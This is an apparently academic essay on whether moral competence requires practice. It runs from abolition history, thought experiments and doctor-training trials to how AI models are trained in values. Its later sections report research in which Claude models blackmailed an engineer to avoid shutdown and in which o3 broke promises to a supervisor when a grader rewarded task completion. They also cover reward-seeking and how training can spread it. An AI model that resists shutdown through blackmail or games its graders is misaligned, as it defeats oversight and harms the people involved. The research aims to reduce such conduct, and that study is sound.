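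The prediction about work is harder to assess. In Jamaica, sugar production fell by about half over the following years, as many freed people left the plantations to farm land of their own. In Barbados, where there was little spare land, production held up. Planters concluded from Jamaica that free labour had failed. But a family that now grew its own food, sold the surplus and sent its children to school was still working, though not for the planter. The experiment had gone badly in Jamaica if success meant producing sugar, but well if it meant that people could run their own lives. No one could choose between these measures from the results alone, so someone had to offer a reason for preferring one. Anderson's approach suggests listening to those who had lived under both arrangements, and the freed people did not ask to go back. That is a good reason to trust their verdict over the planters'.

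A more familiar objection is that one can't conclude much from so few cases. Britain abolished slavery only once, and much else was changing at the time. An evangelical revival had made slavery a religious issue, a reform of Parliament in 1832 had removed many of the planters' allies, and the government paid slave-owners £20 million in compensation. Historians still disagree about how much each of these mattered. Elsewhere, some people drew the opposite lesson from resistance. After enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolution, many slaveholders in the United States decided that they needed stricter control. Even in Britain, the lesson was narrow, since planters replaced many of the freed workers with indentured labourers from India, under conditions that critics called a new form of slavery.

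The philosophers Victor Kumar and Joshua May think that pessimists such as Haidt underestimate moral reasoning because they picture it as one person deducing conclusions from principles. Kumar and May say that much of it consists of comparing cases. Someone who condemns one act but excuses a similar one must find a relevant difference or change her mind about one of them. They also argue that reasoning works best among people who trust and respect one another. They support this partly with modern examples, including the experiments on eating meat, but abolition provides examples too.

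Many Quakers in Pennsylvania and the neighbouring colonies owned slaves in the early eighteenth century. The Quaker preacher John Woolman spent years visiting slaveholders in their homes, arguing with them gently and insisting on paying the slaves who had served him. In 1776, the Quakers' annual meeting in Philadelphia barred its members from owning slaves. Woolman had persuaded fellow Quakers who stood to lose by agreeing with him, but members who refused to free their slaves also faced expulsion, so nobody can now tell how much of the change came from argument and how much from pressure.

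Thomas Clarkson is a purer case. In 1785, as a student at Cambridge, he entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He had no connection with the slave trade and mainly wanted the prize. What he read horrified him, and after winning he could not stop thinking about it. On the way to London, he got off his horse, sat down by the roadside and concluded that if the essay was true, somebody should end the trade. He spent much of the rest of his life trying to do so. Reading and thinking had changed both his beliefs and his conduct, an effect they have not had on most professional ethicists.

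Anderson could reply that Clarkson owned no plantation, and that her claim concerns those who did. This is fair, but it weakens her case against idealized reflection. A thinker who makes no errors of reasoning would not be misled by profit, so he would be more like Clarkson than like a planter. Clarkson did depend on other people's experience. He learned about the trade from a book by the Quaker Anthony Benezet and from the papers of a dead trader, and he later interviewed sailors who had worked on slave ships. Neither he nor anyone else could learn from such sources how 800,000 people would live once they were free, because nobody had yet tried it.

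## Whether competence needs a real history of practice

Thomas Clarkson never worked on a slave ship, but he could use what sailors had learned there. On the strongest version of premise 2, such second-hand experience is never enough, because no agent could be morally competent without practice of its own. Every competent adult has practised at something, so we have to test this claim by imagining someone who has a competent adult's abilities but no history of practice.

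### A wise duplicate

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp, destroyed him and, by coincidence, turned the tree into his exact physical replica. This "Swampman" walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Suppose the same thing happens to the doctor who has had hundreds of conversations with dying patients. The next morning her duplicate goes to the ward, sees that a patient has stopped listening, and asks what the patient would like to know.

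The duplicate seems competent. Its brain matches the doctor's in every detail, so it will notice what she would notice, weigh it as she would and do what she would do. Competence has to be reliable, but something can be reliable without a track record. A new bridge with the same structure as an old one can carry a lorry before any lorry has crossed it.

Davidson would have disagreed. He held that Swampman, his imagined replica, could not recognize Davidson's friends, because it had never met them, and that its words meant nothing, because it had not learned them in the right surroundings. If so, the doctor's duplicate has no thoughts and can't notice that anyone is frightened. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes Jerry Fodor's reply that Swampman means water by "water" because water is what would cause him to use the word. The paper adds that it would be very hard to insist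 that we can't hold Swampman responsible for what he does.

Davidson's view gives little support to defenders of practice even if it is right. He allowed that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right connections with the world, and ordinary contact, such as seeing houses and calling them houses, would supply them. The duplicate would not need to make moral mistakes and learn from them. It does have some false beliefs about its past. For example, it may seem to remember promising a patient on Monday to come back on Tuesday, when the original doctor made that promise. A colleague could explain this in a minute, and the duplicate would presumably go to see the patient anyway.

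Practice could be the usual cause of competence or part of what competence is. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could damage the skin in exactly the same way. Being caused by the sun is part of what sunburn is, while the sun is only a common cause of burns in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel and act in certain ways. Löwenstein's *Know-how as Competence* describes know-how as a complex ability to do something well, guided by an understanding of what that takes. The duplicate could fit both descriptions, since neither mentions how a person acquired the disposition or ability.

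Other philosophers define competence partly by its history, much as a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Linda Zagzebski defines a virtue as an acquired excellence, and some accounts of skill define it as a learned ability. On these definitions the duplicate has neither virtue nor skill, but it has something that works just as well, so its patients have no reason to mind.

Liu (2026) argues that a learner must cultivate virtue to understand it, because being virtuous involves first-person experiences that studying virtue can't provide. That may be true of human learners. But if experiences depend on the brain, the duplicate has the relevant ones from the start. The case therefore refutes the strongest version of premise 2, unless competence depends on something besides the agent's present state. It doesn't suggest a way to become competent, because nobody can rely on lightning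 to produce such a duplicate.

### A pill and a copy

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a transformation machine that would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be. Suppose a pill could give the doctor who has only read about these conversations the brain that ten years of practice would have given him. He would be competent for the same reason as the duplicate, but it is less clear whether he would deserve any credit.

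Alvarez-Abarejo (2025), in *On Virtue Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, argues that no rightly motivated person would use Nozick's machine to become virtuous. The argument draws on Zagzebski's view that people earn credit for a virtue by developing it over a long time, when they could have developed the opposite. Alvarez-Abarejo compares the machine to AI tools that let students get good grades without learning. But a student who hands in a chatbot's essay still can't write one, whereas a doctor who takes a pill to become virtuous really can do what he appears to do. A doctor with good motives would also think of the patients he might hurt during ten years of learning. If he refused the pill to earn his virtue, he would be putting his own credit before their comfort.

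Zagzebski's view is more convincing about credit than about competence. The doctor deserves no credit for ten years of effort he didn't make, but he can earn credit by using the ability he now has, for example by staying with a patient when he is exhausted. Similarly, the duplicate deserves thanks for what it does on the ward, though not for the original doctor's past kindness. Even the original doctor can't take all the credit for her ability, since she was lucky to have supervisors who told her when a conversation had gone badly.

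Suppose a machine copies the experienced doctor's abilities into a 23-year-old medical student. Her long pauses work partly because patients see a calm woman of sixty, and the same pauses from him may look like confusion. He will notice this, because he now notices what she would, but he will have to learn what to do instead. He may also still dread seeing patients cry. If the machine leaves that dread in place, the dread may distort what he sees, but if the machine replaces his feelings along with his habits, there may be little left of him. He also inherits any blind spots she has. He is likely to be fairly competent at once but still need some practice of his own. She deserves most of the credit for the abilities he received.

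In this case somebody did practise. The makers of the pill would also need to know what sort of brain practice produces, and the obvious way to learn that is to study practised people. A defender of premise 2 could therefore retreat to the weaker claim that, apart from freak accidents, all competence comes from somebody's trial and error. Even a foal's ability to stand soon after birth fits this claim, because over many generations most foals that couldn't stand didn't survive to breed. But the claim gives little reason to doubt that a thinker with full information could be competent, since he can use whatever anyone has learned. If he knew enough about brains, he might also work out how practice would change one, even if nobody had practised.

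People who change suddenly tend not to change completely. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the miser Scrooge becomes generous after three ghosts visit him on Christmas Eve. According to The Virtue Blog, Zagzebski thinks Scrooge could have had a sudden insight but not a sudden change of character, because virtue requires insight into particular cases, which comes only from experience. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse likewise says that someone who decides to change still has a lot to learn about people and life. Annas, in a passage that MacIver quotes, points out that Dickens has Scrooge become compassionate over time.

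In *A Christmas Carol*, Dickens seems to have seen the difficulty. The ghosts show Scrooge scenes from his life and other people's more vividly than any book could. He can only watch, so he learns that he has been cruel but gets no practice at being kind. When he next sees his clerk, Bob Cratchit, he pretends to be angry before announcing a pay rise, and Cratchit is so alarmed that he thinks of calling for a straitjacket.

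### Letting the ideal thinker rehearse

A defender of idealized reflection could let the thinker speak to the people in the scenes and see how they respond, which Scrooge couldn't do. His reflection would then include simulated practice, which would put premise 3 in doubt. A critic can answer with a dilemma.

(i) If the simulation is thin, it may miss what people learn from real stakes, from surprise and from other people's responses.

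(ii) If it includes all of these, it is practice, and the defender has given up the claim that reflection alone is enough.

Full information may not be enough to make a thin simulation a substitute for practice. A thinker who can predict exactly what a patient would say can't be surprised by her. To be surprised, he would have to forget what he knows, as Sobel's judge does between lives. To regret a mistake as a real doctor would, he might have to believe that he had hurt a real person. He would then be acting, failing and adjusting in what he takes to be his own life, and it is hard to see what his practice would lack.

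Many defenders could accept (ii). Railton could say that the adviser has practised and leave the rest of his theory unchanged. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition already refers to people who had grown up together. Accepting (ii) is harder for someone who thinks that experience is only a slow route to what reflection alone could reach, because they would be conceding that the thinker needs experience as well.

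The dilemma also treats richness as a single scale, but a simulation can be rich in one way and thin in another. When a pilot rehearses an engine failure in a flight simulator, the failure can come without warning and the controls respond much as they would in the air, but nobody can die. If people learn mostly from surprise and from the responses to what they do, a simulation could teach nearly everything that practice does without real stakes. A critic would have to show that people also learn something from the stakes themselves. Doctors who rehearse difficult conversations with actors are in roughly the pilot's position, and researchers have tested what happens when these doctors go back to their patients.

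### Rehearsal and real patients

Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues (2002), in *Efficacy of a Cancer Research UK communication skills training model for oncologists*, reported the first results of the trial in which oncologists role-played with actors. They randomly assigned doctors from 34 British cancer centres to receive the course, written feedback on their own consultations, both or neither. They filmed each doctor with six to ten real patients before the training and three months after it, with 2,407 patients in all. Doctors who took the course asked better questions and expressed empathy 69% more often than those who didn't.

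The researchers found little evidence that the written feedback helped. Fallowfield and colleagues write that it contained an analysis of the doctor's filmed consultations, patients' comments and satisfaction scores, and suggestions for change. It also compared the doctor's estimate of each patient's distress with what the patient reported. It is hard to think of better reading for a doctor who wants to improve. This result is some of the best evidence that people need to rehearse these skills and not just read about them. However, the course also gave doctors three days away from work with an expert facilitator, and some doctors may barely have read the feedback.

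Some skills developed later. Doctors interrupted patients 32 times in total in the filmed consultations at the three-month assessment, but only six times at the next assessment a year later. The researchers had by then offered the course to the control group, so they had no untrained doctors for comparison. They suggest that doctors kept using their new skills because they found them effective in the clinic. If so, the doctors continued to learn through real consultations after practising in role-play.

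Valerie Shilling, Jenkins and Fallowfield reported in 2003 that the training had only a small positive effect on patients' satisfaction, and that the effect could have been due to chance.

J. Randall Curtis and colleagues used patients' opinions as the main test in a trial published in 2013. They randomly assigned 391 internal medicine trainees and 81 trainee nurse practitioners, at universities in Washington and South Carolina, to simulation-based training or their usual education. The training consisted of eight four-hour sessions and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, included discussing resuscitation and holding family conferences. Medical Xpress' *Simulation-based communication training does not improve quality of end-of-life care* (2013) reports that 1,717 patients then rated 345 of the trainees.

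Patients rated the trained group's communication 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, after statistical adjustment. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 0.9, so the true effect could have been nothing or a worthwhile improvement. Families' ratings differed by only 0.1. The trained group's patients also scored 2.2 points higher on a 24-point scale of depression symptoms. A patient who has understood for the first time that she is dying might well be sadder, so this doesn't prove that the conversations were worse.

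In an editorial on the trial, the physicians Jeffrey Chi and Abraham Verghese suggested that patients have no training in judging communication, that the improvement may have been too small for them to notice, or that trainees may have forgotten what they learned. Patients gave their ratings over ten months, not straight after a particular conversation. The physician Alex Smith was more struck by the difference between a quiet 15 minutes with an actor and a day on the ward, where a first-year trainee may have worked all night, have to leave by 11:30 and hear a pager go off every three minutes. Smith noted that the patients of first-year trainees accounted for more of the increase in depression, and suspected that the course gave these trainees the confidence to start difficult conversations but not enough skill to carry them through. On this reading, the simulation left out important conditions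 under which trainees would have to use what they had learned.

A Japanese trial had more encouraging results. Stovall (2015), in *Oncology Communication Skills Training*, describes how Maiko Fujimori and colleagues randomly assigned 30 oncologists to a two-day workshop with role-play or to no workshop. Afterwards, patients of the trained oncologists were less depressed than the other patients and trusted their doctors more, but were no more satisfied with how their doctors communicated. Fujimori's team had based the workshop on what Japanese patients said they wanted, and the participants were oncologists with patients of their own, not first-year trainees. The participants had volunteered from a group of 153, so they may have been unusually keen to improve.

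Cochrane's *Do courses aimed at improving the way healthcare professionals communicate with people* reviews 17 randomized trials with 1,240 professionals in cancer care. Training probably increased the empathy they showed by about 0.18 standard deviations. The review found no difference in patients' satisfaction or in how patients perceived the professionals' skills, but this evidence is very uncertain. There is stronger evidence that training did not make professionals better at drawing out patients' concerns.

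Of these measures, drawing out concerns comes closest to testing whether a doctor notices what matters morally. Most of the others count particular kinds of speech, such as open questions and expressions of empathy, so they mainly test whether a doctor can carry out a decision well. They barely test how well the doctor weighs considerations, since a doctor could score highly while telling a patient something that should have waited until after Midsummer. They also miss the doctor who lets his shift end without speaking to the patient, because researchers can score only conversations that take place. A charming doctor who wanted to push patients into an unsuitable drug trial might score very well.

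The trials therefore give decent evidence that rehearsal without real patients can teach people to speak differently to real ones. They give much less evidence that it makes anyone morally competent. None of them compared practice with actors to equally well-supervised practice with real patients, so they can't show how much the lack of real stakes matters.

Low stakes may even help. *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with people who had practised with a simulated cancer patient. One had tried new approaches because "there was no risk of hurting a real patient". Participants rated the feedback at 4.7 out of 5 but the patient's realism at only 3.4, and some found her creepy. She said things that few dying people would say, such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions". The participants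 still improved when they next talked to an actor, so a simulation doesn't have to be very lifelike to teach something.

### Choosing the lives, and the people in them

If these simulations are not detailed enough, the ideal thinker could have richer ones, up to whole simulated lives. Somebody would have to choose which lives to include, because practice can make people worse as well as better. Thirty simulated years as a prison officer, for example, might leave the thinker callous. If he chooses the lives himself, he relies on the judgement that the simulations were supposed to train, and if someone else chooses, that person's values affect what he learns.

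Existing simulations have this problem on a small scale. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) describes a newer version of the simulated patient, with 24 clinical scenarios and a language model that scores learners on whether they empower the patient, are explicit and show empathy. The 59 clinicians and students who tried it scored higher in their second conversation than in their first, although there was no control group. These skills are sensible to teach, but a patient who wants her son to hear the prognosis first and decide how much to tell her might not want an explicit doctor. A learner who practised only with patients who preferred directness could do well in every scenario and still misjudge her.

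The order of the lives also matters, as it did for Sobel's judge. A doctor whose first simulated patient collapses at the news may become cautious, and then attribute the next twenty patients' relief to luck. One could run the same lives in many orders and trust only the conclusions reached in every order. That would remove some of the chance effects of order, but it might leave the thinker with no view on the hardest questions. It would also mean running each life many times, which would be a serious matter if the people in it could suffer.

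Practising on simulated people could harm them. An actor playing a dying woman goes home afterwards, but a simulated woman detailed enough to be frightened would have no life outside the simulation, and a learner who needed a hundred attempts would have frightened a hundred people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for wrongs done to conscious beings inside a computer. A simulation might avoid this if its people behaved exactly like real ones without feeling anything, but nobody knows whether that is possible. The thinker might also have to believe that they could feel, or he would learn to treat people as though he could not hurt them.

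Defining what is good by what a thinker would conclude after living such lives harms nobody, because the definition doesn't require anyone to simulate them. But simulating them may be the only reliable way to find out what she would conclude. The people in the simulation would then suffer from the thinker's mistakes while she learns, as a trainee's first patients do now.

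## Training AI systems with examples, reasons and feedback

Developers can let a language model make many of its first mistakes with invented users, whereas trainee doctors make some of theirs with real patients. Developers also choose what the model reads, whose conduct it copies and which of its attempts count as successes. They can vary each of these separately, which nobody can do with a child.

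A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In a first stage called pretraining, developers train it on a huge collection of human writing, slightly adjusting its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. Afterwards, the model can continue almost any text, including a villain's speech.

Developers then have three main ways to teach it values. They can train it on documents that describe and justify those values, such as essays or stories about an honest AI, using the same procedure as pretraining. They can train it on demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour, usually conversations in which an assistant responds well. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be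 a person, a program that checks whether code runs, or another language model with a list of criteria.

Reinforcement learning is the training method most like practice, because the model acts and correction changes how it acts next. But most of it falls outside this report's definition of practice, since the situations are artificial and the only consequence is a score. A model can't learn from a low score alone what went wrong, whereas a doctor whose patient starts to cry may find out what upset the patient.

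Training on demonstrations is closer to imitation. The model copies words without learning how people react to them, like the student who borrows a consultant's phrases. Training on documents resembles the first doctor's reading. It resembles reflection when the documents give reasons why one act is better than another. But a person who reflects can reject a bad argument, whereas this training makes the model more likely to produce the argument's sentences whether the argument is good or bad.

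A person may change her mind after reading one persuasive essay, but training typically changes a model a little with each of thousands of essays. This gradual change is more like Aristotle's habituation. A model comes closest to reflection when it reasons in writing before it answers, or criticizes and rewrites its own draft. Developers can then train it on the result, so that a conclusion it reached by reasoning becomes a habit.

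### A constitution that asks for ethical practice

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have and which it also uses in training. The philosopher Amanda Askell is its main author, and Joe Carlsmith, who imagined galaxy Joe, wrote significant parts. They write that they care less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about its "ethical practice", which they explain as "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context". They point out that many people with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely, as Sliwa's Julie does. By practice they mean good conduct, not the repeated, corrected action that might teach it.

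Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly, but like McDowell, they doubt that rules can anticipate every case. They also worry that a rule can teach a model unintended lessons. If Claude had to recommend professional help whenever someone raised an emotional topic, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

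Anthropic compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgement instead of following a checklist. But those professionals earned that trust over years of work, while Anthropic hopes Claude will deserve it once it understands the relevant considerations.

People disagree about whether the document is a work of virtue ethics. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026), a legal scholar who now works at Anthropic, calls it Aristotelian to its core because it aims at a character with practical wisdom rather than obedience to rules. Critics reply that much of the document consists of rules about actions. It contains seven absolute prohibitions, rules out even white lies, and generally puts human oversight of AI above Claude's other ethical values. Askell and Carlsmith defend the priority on oversight by arguing that training is imperfect and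 may give a model bad values without anyone noticing. Some critics would instead train a model by scoring each response on how closely it resembles what ordinary people think an ideally virtuous person would do. A model trained this way might just learn to look virtuous to ordinary people.

The description of Claude's character seems broadly Aristotelian, but Aristotle also had a view about how people acquire such a character, and we can't tell from a description whether training will produce it. Rozenshtein says no one knows how to train phronesis, or practical wisdom. He also notes that virtue ethics traditionally assumes a community with shared practices, whereas Claude's users live all over the world and hold very different values.

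### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a serious fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's email and learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they could no longer serve their goal if Kyle wiped them.

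At that time, almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model relied in unfamiliar situations on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers used three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first generated similar scenarios, in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the responses in which the assistant did not use those means. Its average rate of misconduct across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

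They then produced new demonstrations by giving the model extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They removed these instructions before training. As before, the assistant in the new responses refused to do anything unethical, but it discussed its values and obligations more. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on almost three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

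The first set of responses also included some reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues quote, an AI that assesses damaged ships decides not to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. The second set gave fuller reasons, but the extra instructions also emphasized particular values, such as openness and respect for human decisions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of those values.

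The researchers achieved the same improvement with conversations in which Claude faces no temptation and instead advises a user on an ethical problem. For example, a security engineer at a power company wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes. Claude suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, proposes ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

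Training a model on about 3 million tokens of advice about other people's dilemmas improved its behavior in its own dilemmas as much as training it on 85 million tokens of refusals in scenarios close to the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misconduct.

Claude wrote most of this advice itself. It drafted a user's problem based on part of the constitution, rewrote the problem, and answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Kutasov and colleagues left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. The rate of misconduct was 2% when they skipped rewriting the problems, about the same as with the full procedure, but 19% when they skipped rewriting the answers, not much better than before any of this training.

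This result shows that training a model on ethical advice is not enough. The unrevised answers presumably contained plenty of reasons, since Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. The revised answers were much better in some way, but we can't tell whether they were better reasoned or closer to Anthropic's values. The rewriting resembles half of reflective equilibrium, because Claude adjusted its judgement about a case to fit the principles but could not adjust the principles to fit the case.

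Who or what judges the answers also matters. The researchers had tried selecting demonstrations with a program that Anthropic used to score responses, and this worked even worse than their first method. They think the program's scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations. Trainees on a hospital ward can likewise learn badly from a supervisor with poor judgment.

### How documents change what examples teach

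Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The stories let the researchers describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation.

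The change was incomplete in that a trained model's answers fit the constitution to different degrees depending on whether researchers asked what Claude thinks or what the model itself thinks. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. This is a little like Aristotle's young man, who can say the right words about how to live without believing them, but a difference between two sets of answers is weak evidence about what a model believes.

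Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used a deliberately trivial example to test how documents affect what a model learns from demonstrations. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie, and makes other similar choices, may prefer cheap things or American things, or may just like those cheeses. They trained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical demonstrations about cheese. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred more affordable art, transport and clothes, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

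Wittgenstein's learner, who is taught to add 2 but goes from 1000 to 1004, faces a similar difficulty. The cheese experiment shows that explanations can make the intended interpretation much more likely in a model that has already learned a great deal about prices and countries. It doesn't show that they can rule out every misunderstanding.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct. They wrote a guide to good behaviour for an AI that might lose its position, and trained models on documents about this guide. The guide explained how a fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short, simple conversations, but in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent, found out that it might be replaced, and could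 leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this.

| Rate of misconduct | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone also did much less than combining them with demonstrations. The two seem to supply different things, since the documents explain the values and why they matter, and the demonstrations show an assistant acting on them. Even so, the third row doesn't show that practice is necessary, because the model copied the demonstrations and received no correction for its own attempts.

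Adding documents may help less when there are more demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that were also trained on documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many demonstrations to do equally well. But with the largest sets, Qwen3 did about as well when trained only on demonstrations with written reasoning, and both methods brought its misconduct close to zero. Enough demonstrations of this kind may therefore make a separate explanation unnecessary. However, the test had become too easy to show a difference between the methods, and these demonstrations already contained reasons.

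A further experiment compared rules with explained values. All the models learned the same five rules. Some learned only these, some also learned the reasons behind them, and others also learned many detailed rules, in a guide as long as the one with reasons. Adding either reasons or detailed rules reduced misconduct.

Reasons had a clearer advantage against one fault, reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This supports Askell and Carlsmith's preference for explaining rules but gives developers little reason to stop writing them, because more detailed rules also helped and the five rules tested, which concern an AI's own survival, cover far less than a doctor's duties.

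### What graded attempts can teach

Practice with good feedback can also improve a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks it practised. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes an experiment at OpenAI in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and caution. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real. A response scored well if it clearly withdrew the claim and gave only information that the user could check.

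On 44 of 53 other tests, the resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training, and it did clearly worse on only three. In another version, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model cheated less on coding tasks and deceived people less. Jagadeesh and colleagues think the training strengthened broad traits, which would be a more encouraging result than the one Adams cites about honesty in children. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with one open model but found much weaker effects in others. They suspect their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

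However, a model can score well for the wrong reason, just as a girl might share her cake only because her father is watching. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar fault, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model forms a belief about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to fit. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can distinguish this model from one that does those things for their own sake.

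Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for such faults, therefore separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leaders want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a period of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

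The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on whether honesty would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number. Stray text suggested that a grader would reward an even one, and the model answered 4.

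The late version had broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. They made it honest when honesty seemed to be rewarded. This version also had not received the safety training that companies give models before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on details of a model and its training that researchers don't yet understand.

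### Why variety may not help

Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would prevent reward-seeking. A trick that satisfies one grader often fails with another, but they argue that a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will satisfy all of them, so training will have nothing to penalize.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread even though no grader rewards it. The paper uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, when attempts multiply in proportion to their scores, it is:

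change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and score / average score

Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model thinks about what the grader will check in half of its attempts. Those attempts score 0.7 on average and the others score 0.5, so the overall average is 0.6. The covariance between this trait and the score is 0.05. Dividing that by the average score gives about 0.08, so the trait's share rises from 50% to about 58% in the next round. Real training does not multiply attempts in exactly this way. But in a simulation where the score depended only on the quality of an action, a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. Training could not increase the trait if no attempt showed it at the start.

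In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework for measuring such pressures, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework predicts that if developers make training more varied without using more computing power, strategies that work across many tasks will gain an advantage. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task instead of one, a trick that works on only one of them gets a hundredth of the training, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards may help on all of them. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even when it starts out very rare.

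Trying to do what people actually need also works across many tasks, as long as the graders reward it, so variety could favour either this motive or reward-seeking over narrow tricks. The reward-seeker gains an advantage over the well-motivated model mainly where the graders make mistakes. This may explain why variety helped in Anthropic's experiments even though it could be dangerous in theory. Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct on their tests fell faster when they varied the instructions in safety training and described tools that the model did not need.

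If training can only strengthen traits that a model already shows, then what the model learns before it starts practising matters. Documents and demonstrations can make honest attempts more common at the start, which gives reinforcement learning more of them to reward. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and using both produced a better model than reinforcement learning without the documents. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that documents would protect a model whose graders reward cheating.

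### Whether reasons replace practice or guide it

These experiments can be read as evidence that training on reasons improves conduct more than practice does. After training on giving people advice about their problems, Claude refused to blackmail someone in a test, although it had not trained on similar situations. Thinking about other people's dilemmas seems to improve the conduct of professional ethicists less. The difference may be that a language model produces text both when it gives advice and when it acts, so training on one can easily change the other. But an ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong still has to resist eating it.

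However, the comparison that seems to favour reasons most shows the limits of imitation, not of practice, because the model whose misconduct fell only to 15% had copied refusals without attempting any itself. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same scenarios for reinforcement learning with appropriate rewards, so practice could apparently teach much the same thing when the grader was good. Jagadeesh and colleagues also produced broad improvements by scoring a model's attempts, without showing it an explanation of why honesty matters.

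The evidence fits better with the view that reasons guide practice. In the cheese experiment, the reasons given to the model determined which lesson it drew from identical examples. Reasons also made demonstrations much more effective. Annas might expect this, since she thinks a pupil has to understand what to take from her teacher. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, the reasons were in the grading criteria and determined which attempts training would strengthen. The o3 experiment suggests what may happen when scores reward success and the model is given no better reason to keep a promise.

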